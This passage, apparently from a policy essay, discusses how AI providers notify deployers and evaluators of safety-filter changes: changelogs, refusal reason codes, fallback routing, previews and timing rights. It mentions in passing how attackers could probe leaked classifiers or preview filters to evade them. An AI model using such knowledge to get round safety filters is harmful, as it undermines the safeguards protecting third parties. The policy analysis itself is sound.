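| Confidential notice to evaluators | Independent scrutiny, but no help with their own products | Good, if the evaluators can respond quickly | Little, unless someone leaks it |

A short changelog entry can be useful. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) summarise in a few sentences an August update to the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. An entry of that length for Azure's filter could have answered Donoher's question. But a bad change can still cause problems after users are told about it. When Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, it explained the change within the product and let users reverse it, but most kept the new default and users still complained.

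Published prompts show exactly what has changed, provided that they match the ones in use. That was doubtful for xAI's collection, which was updated by hand. Prompts don't show how a retrained classifier has changed, and publishing the classifier's weights would let attackers test attacks on it in private.

Reason codes are the most useful kind of notice for a deployer trying to explain a sudden rise in refusals. Anthropic's codes distinguish hacking, biology, frontier AI development, attempts to extract the model's reasoning, and other harms, although some refusals have no category. If another model answers, the response includes its name. The deployer still has to decide whether to tell its users, who may not otherwise know that a different model answered.

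The codes don't identify the version of the rule. If hacking refusals double overnight, the deployer can't tell whether Anthropic changed the filter or customers changed their behaviour. A version number in each response would show whether the filter had changed, without revealing what it looks for. Deployers also have to check which model each response names, because the fallback marker is sometimes missing. After one fallback, Anthropic may send the rest of a conversation straight to the substitute model for about an hour, and those later responses don't carry the marker.

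Providers already give notice before they retire models. Google Cloud's *Model versions* says that Google announces a model's retirement date once the next stable version is out, and blocks new access a month before that date. Advance notice would also suit planned filter changes that could break products. If a change fixes a vulnerability, the provider should announce which kinds of legitimate request it may affect, without describing the attack.

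Outside evaluators can examine details that a provider cannot safely publish. Anthropic already gives some evaluators versions of its models with and without harmlessness training, and uses their findings in launch decisions. A provider could also show evaluators the exact rule change, much as it may have to report some changes to regulators. The evaluators could then state publicly whether the change does what the provider claims. But they cannot tell a deployer, such as a hospital, whether its own software will still work, so deployers also need public notice.

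In an emergency, the provider can combine these forms by releasing the fix immediately, briefing evaluators confidentially, and stating in a published entry that a hacking filter is now stricter and may block more debugging requests. It can publish the details once attackers can no longer use the flaw.

### Who chooses the timing

Deployers should have no right to postpone an urgent fix to a filter that blocks help with weapons or hacking, because the victims of a delay may be people who have never used the deployer's product. Attackers can also become deployers by opening an account, and they would choose to keep the old filter. CrowdStrike's customers can now choose when they receive detection updates, but a customer that waits mainly puts its own computers at risk.

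Even a small exception can undo much of the benefit of a quick release. If deployers with 2% of traffic wait 14 days to apply the new rule, the exposure is the same as leaving all traffic unprotected for nearly seven hours. The real exposure would probably be larger, because attackers would move to the products that were still unprotected.

The case for letting deployers decline a rule change is stronger when the new rule is looser. A homework service for children may want to keep a strict filter on violence after the provider relaxes it for adults, and its choice endangers nobody else. The provider would have to keep the old filter running, which costs money and becomes harder as models change. It could therefore set an end date that gives the deployer time to build a replacement.

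Deployers can also reasonably choose what happens after a request is blocked. Anthropic lets them name up to three fallback models from a permitted list, so they can use ones they have already tested. If they choose its default routing instead, Anthropic can change the fallback model without asking them. The permitted list lets deployers choose compatible models while Anthropic decides which models may answer a risky request.

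Before a planned tightening of a rule, the provider could run the new filter without enforcing it and report its decision to deployers with each response. Deployers could run their contract tests against this preview and report false blocks before the release date. For filters against catastrophic misuse, the provider should limit the preview to vetted deployers, since attackers could use it to practice evading the filter. A deployer should be able to delay the release by showing that the new filter blocks questions about overdoses, but not just because it hasn't finished testing.
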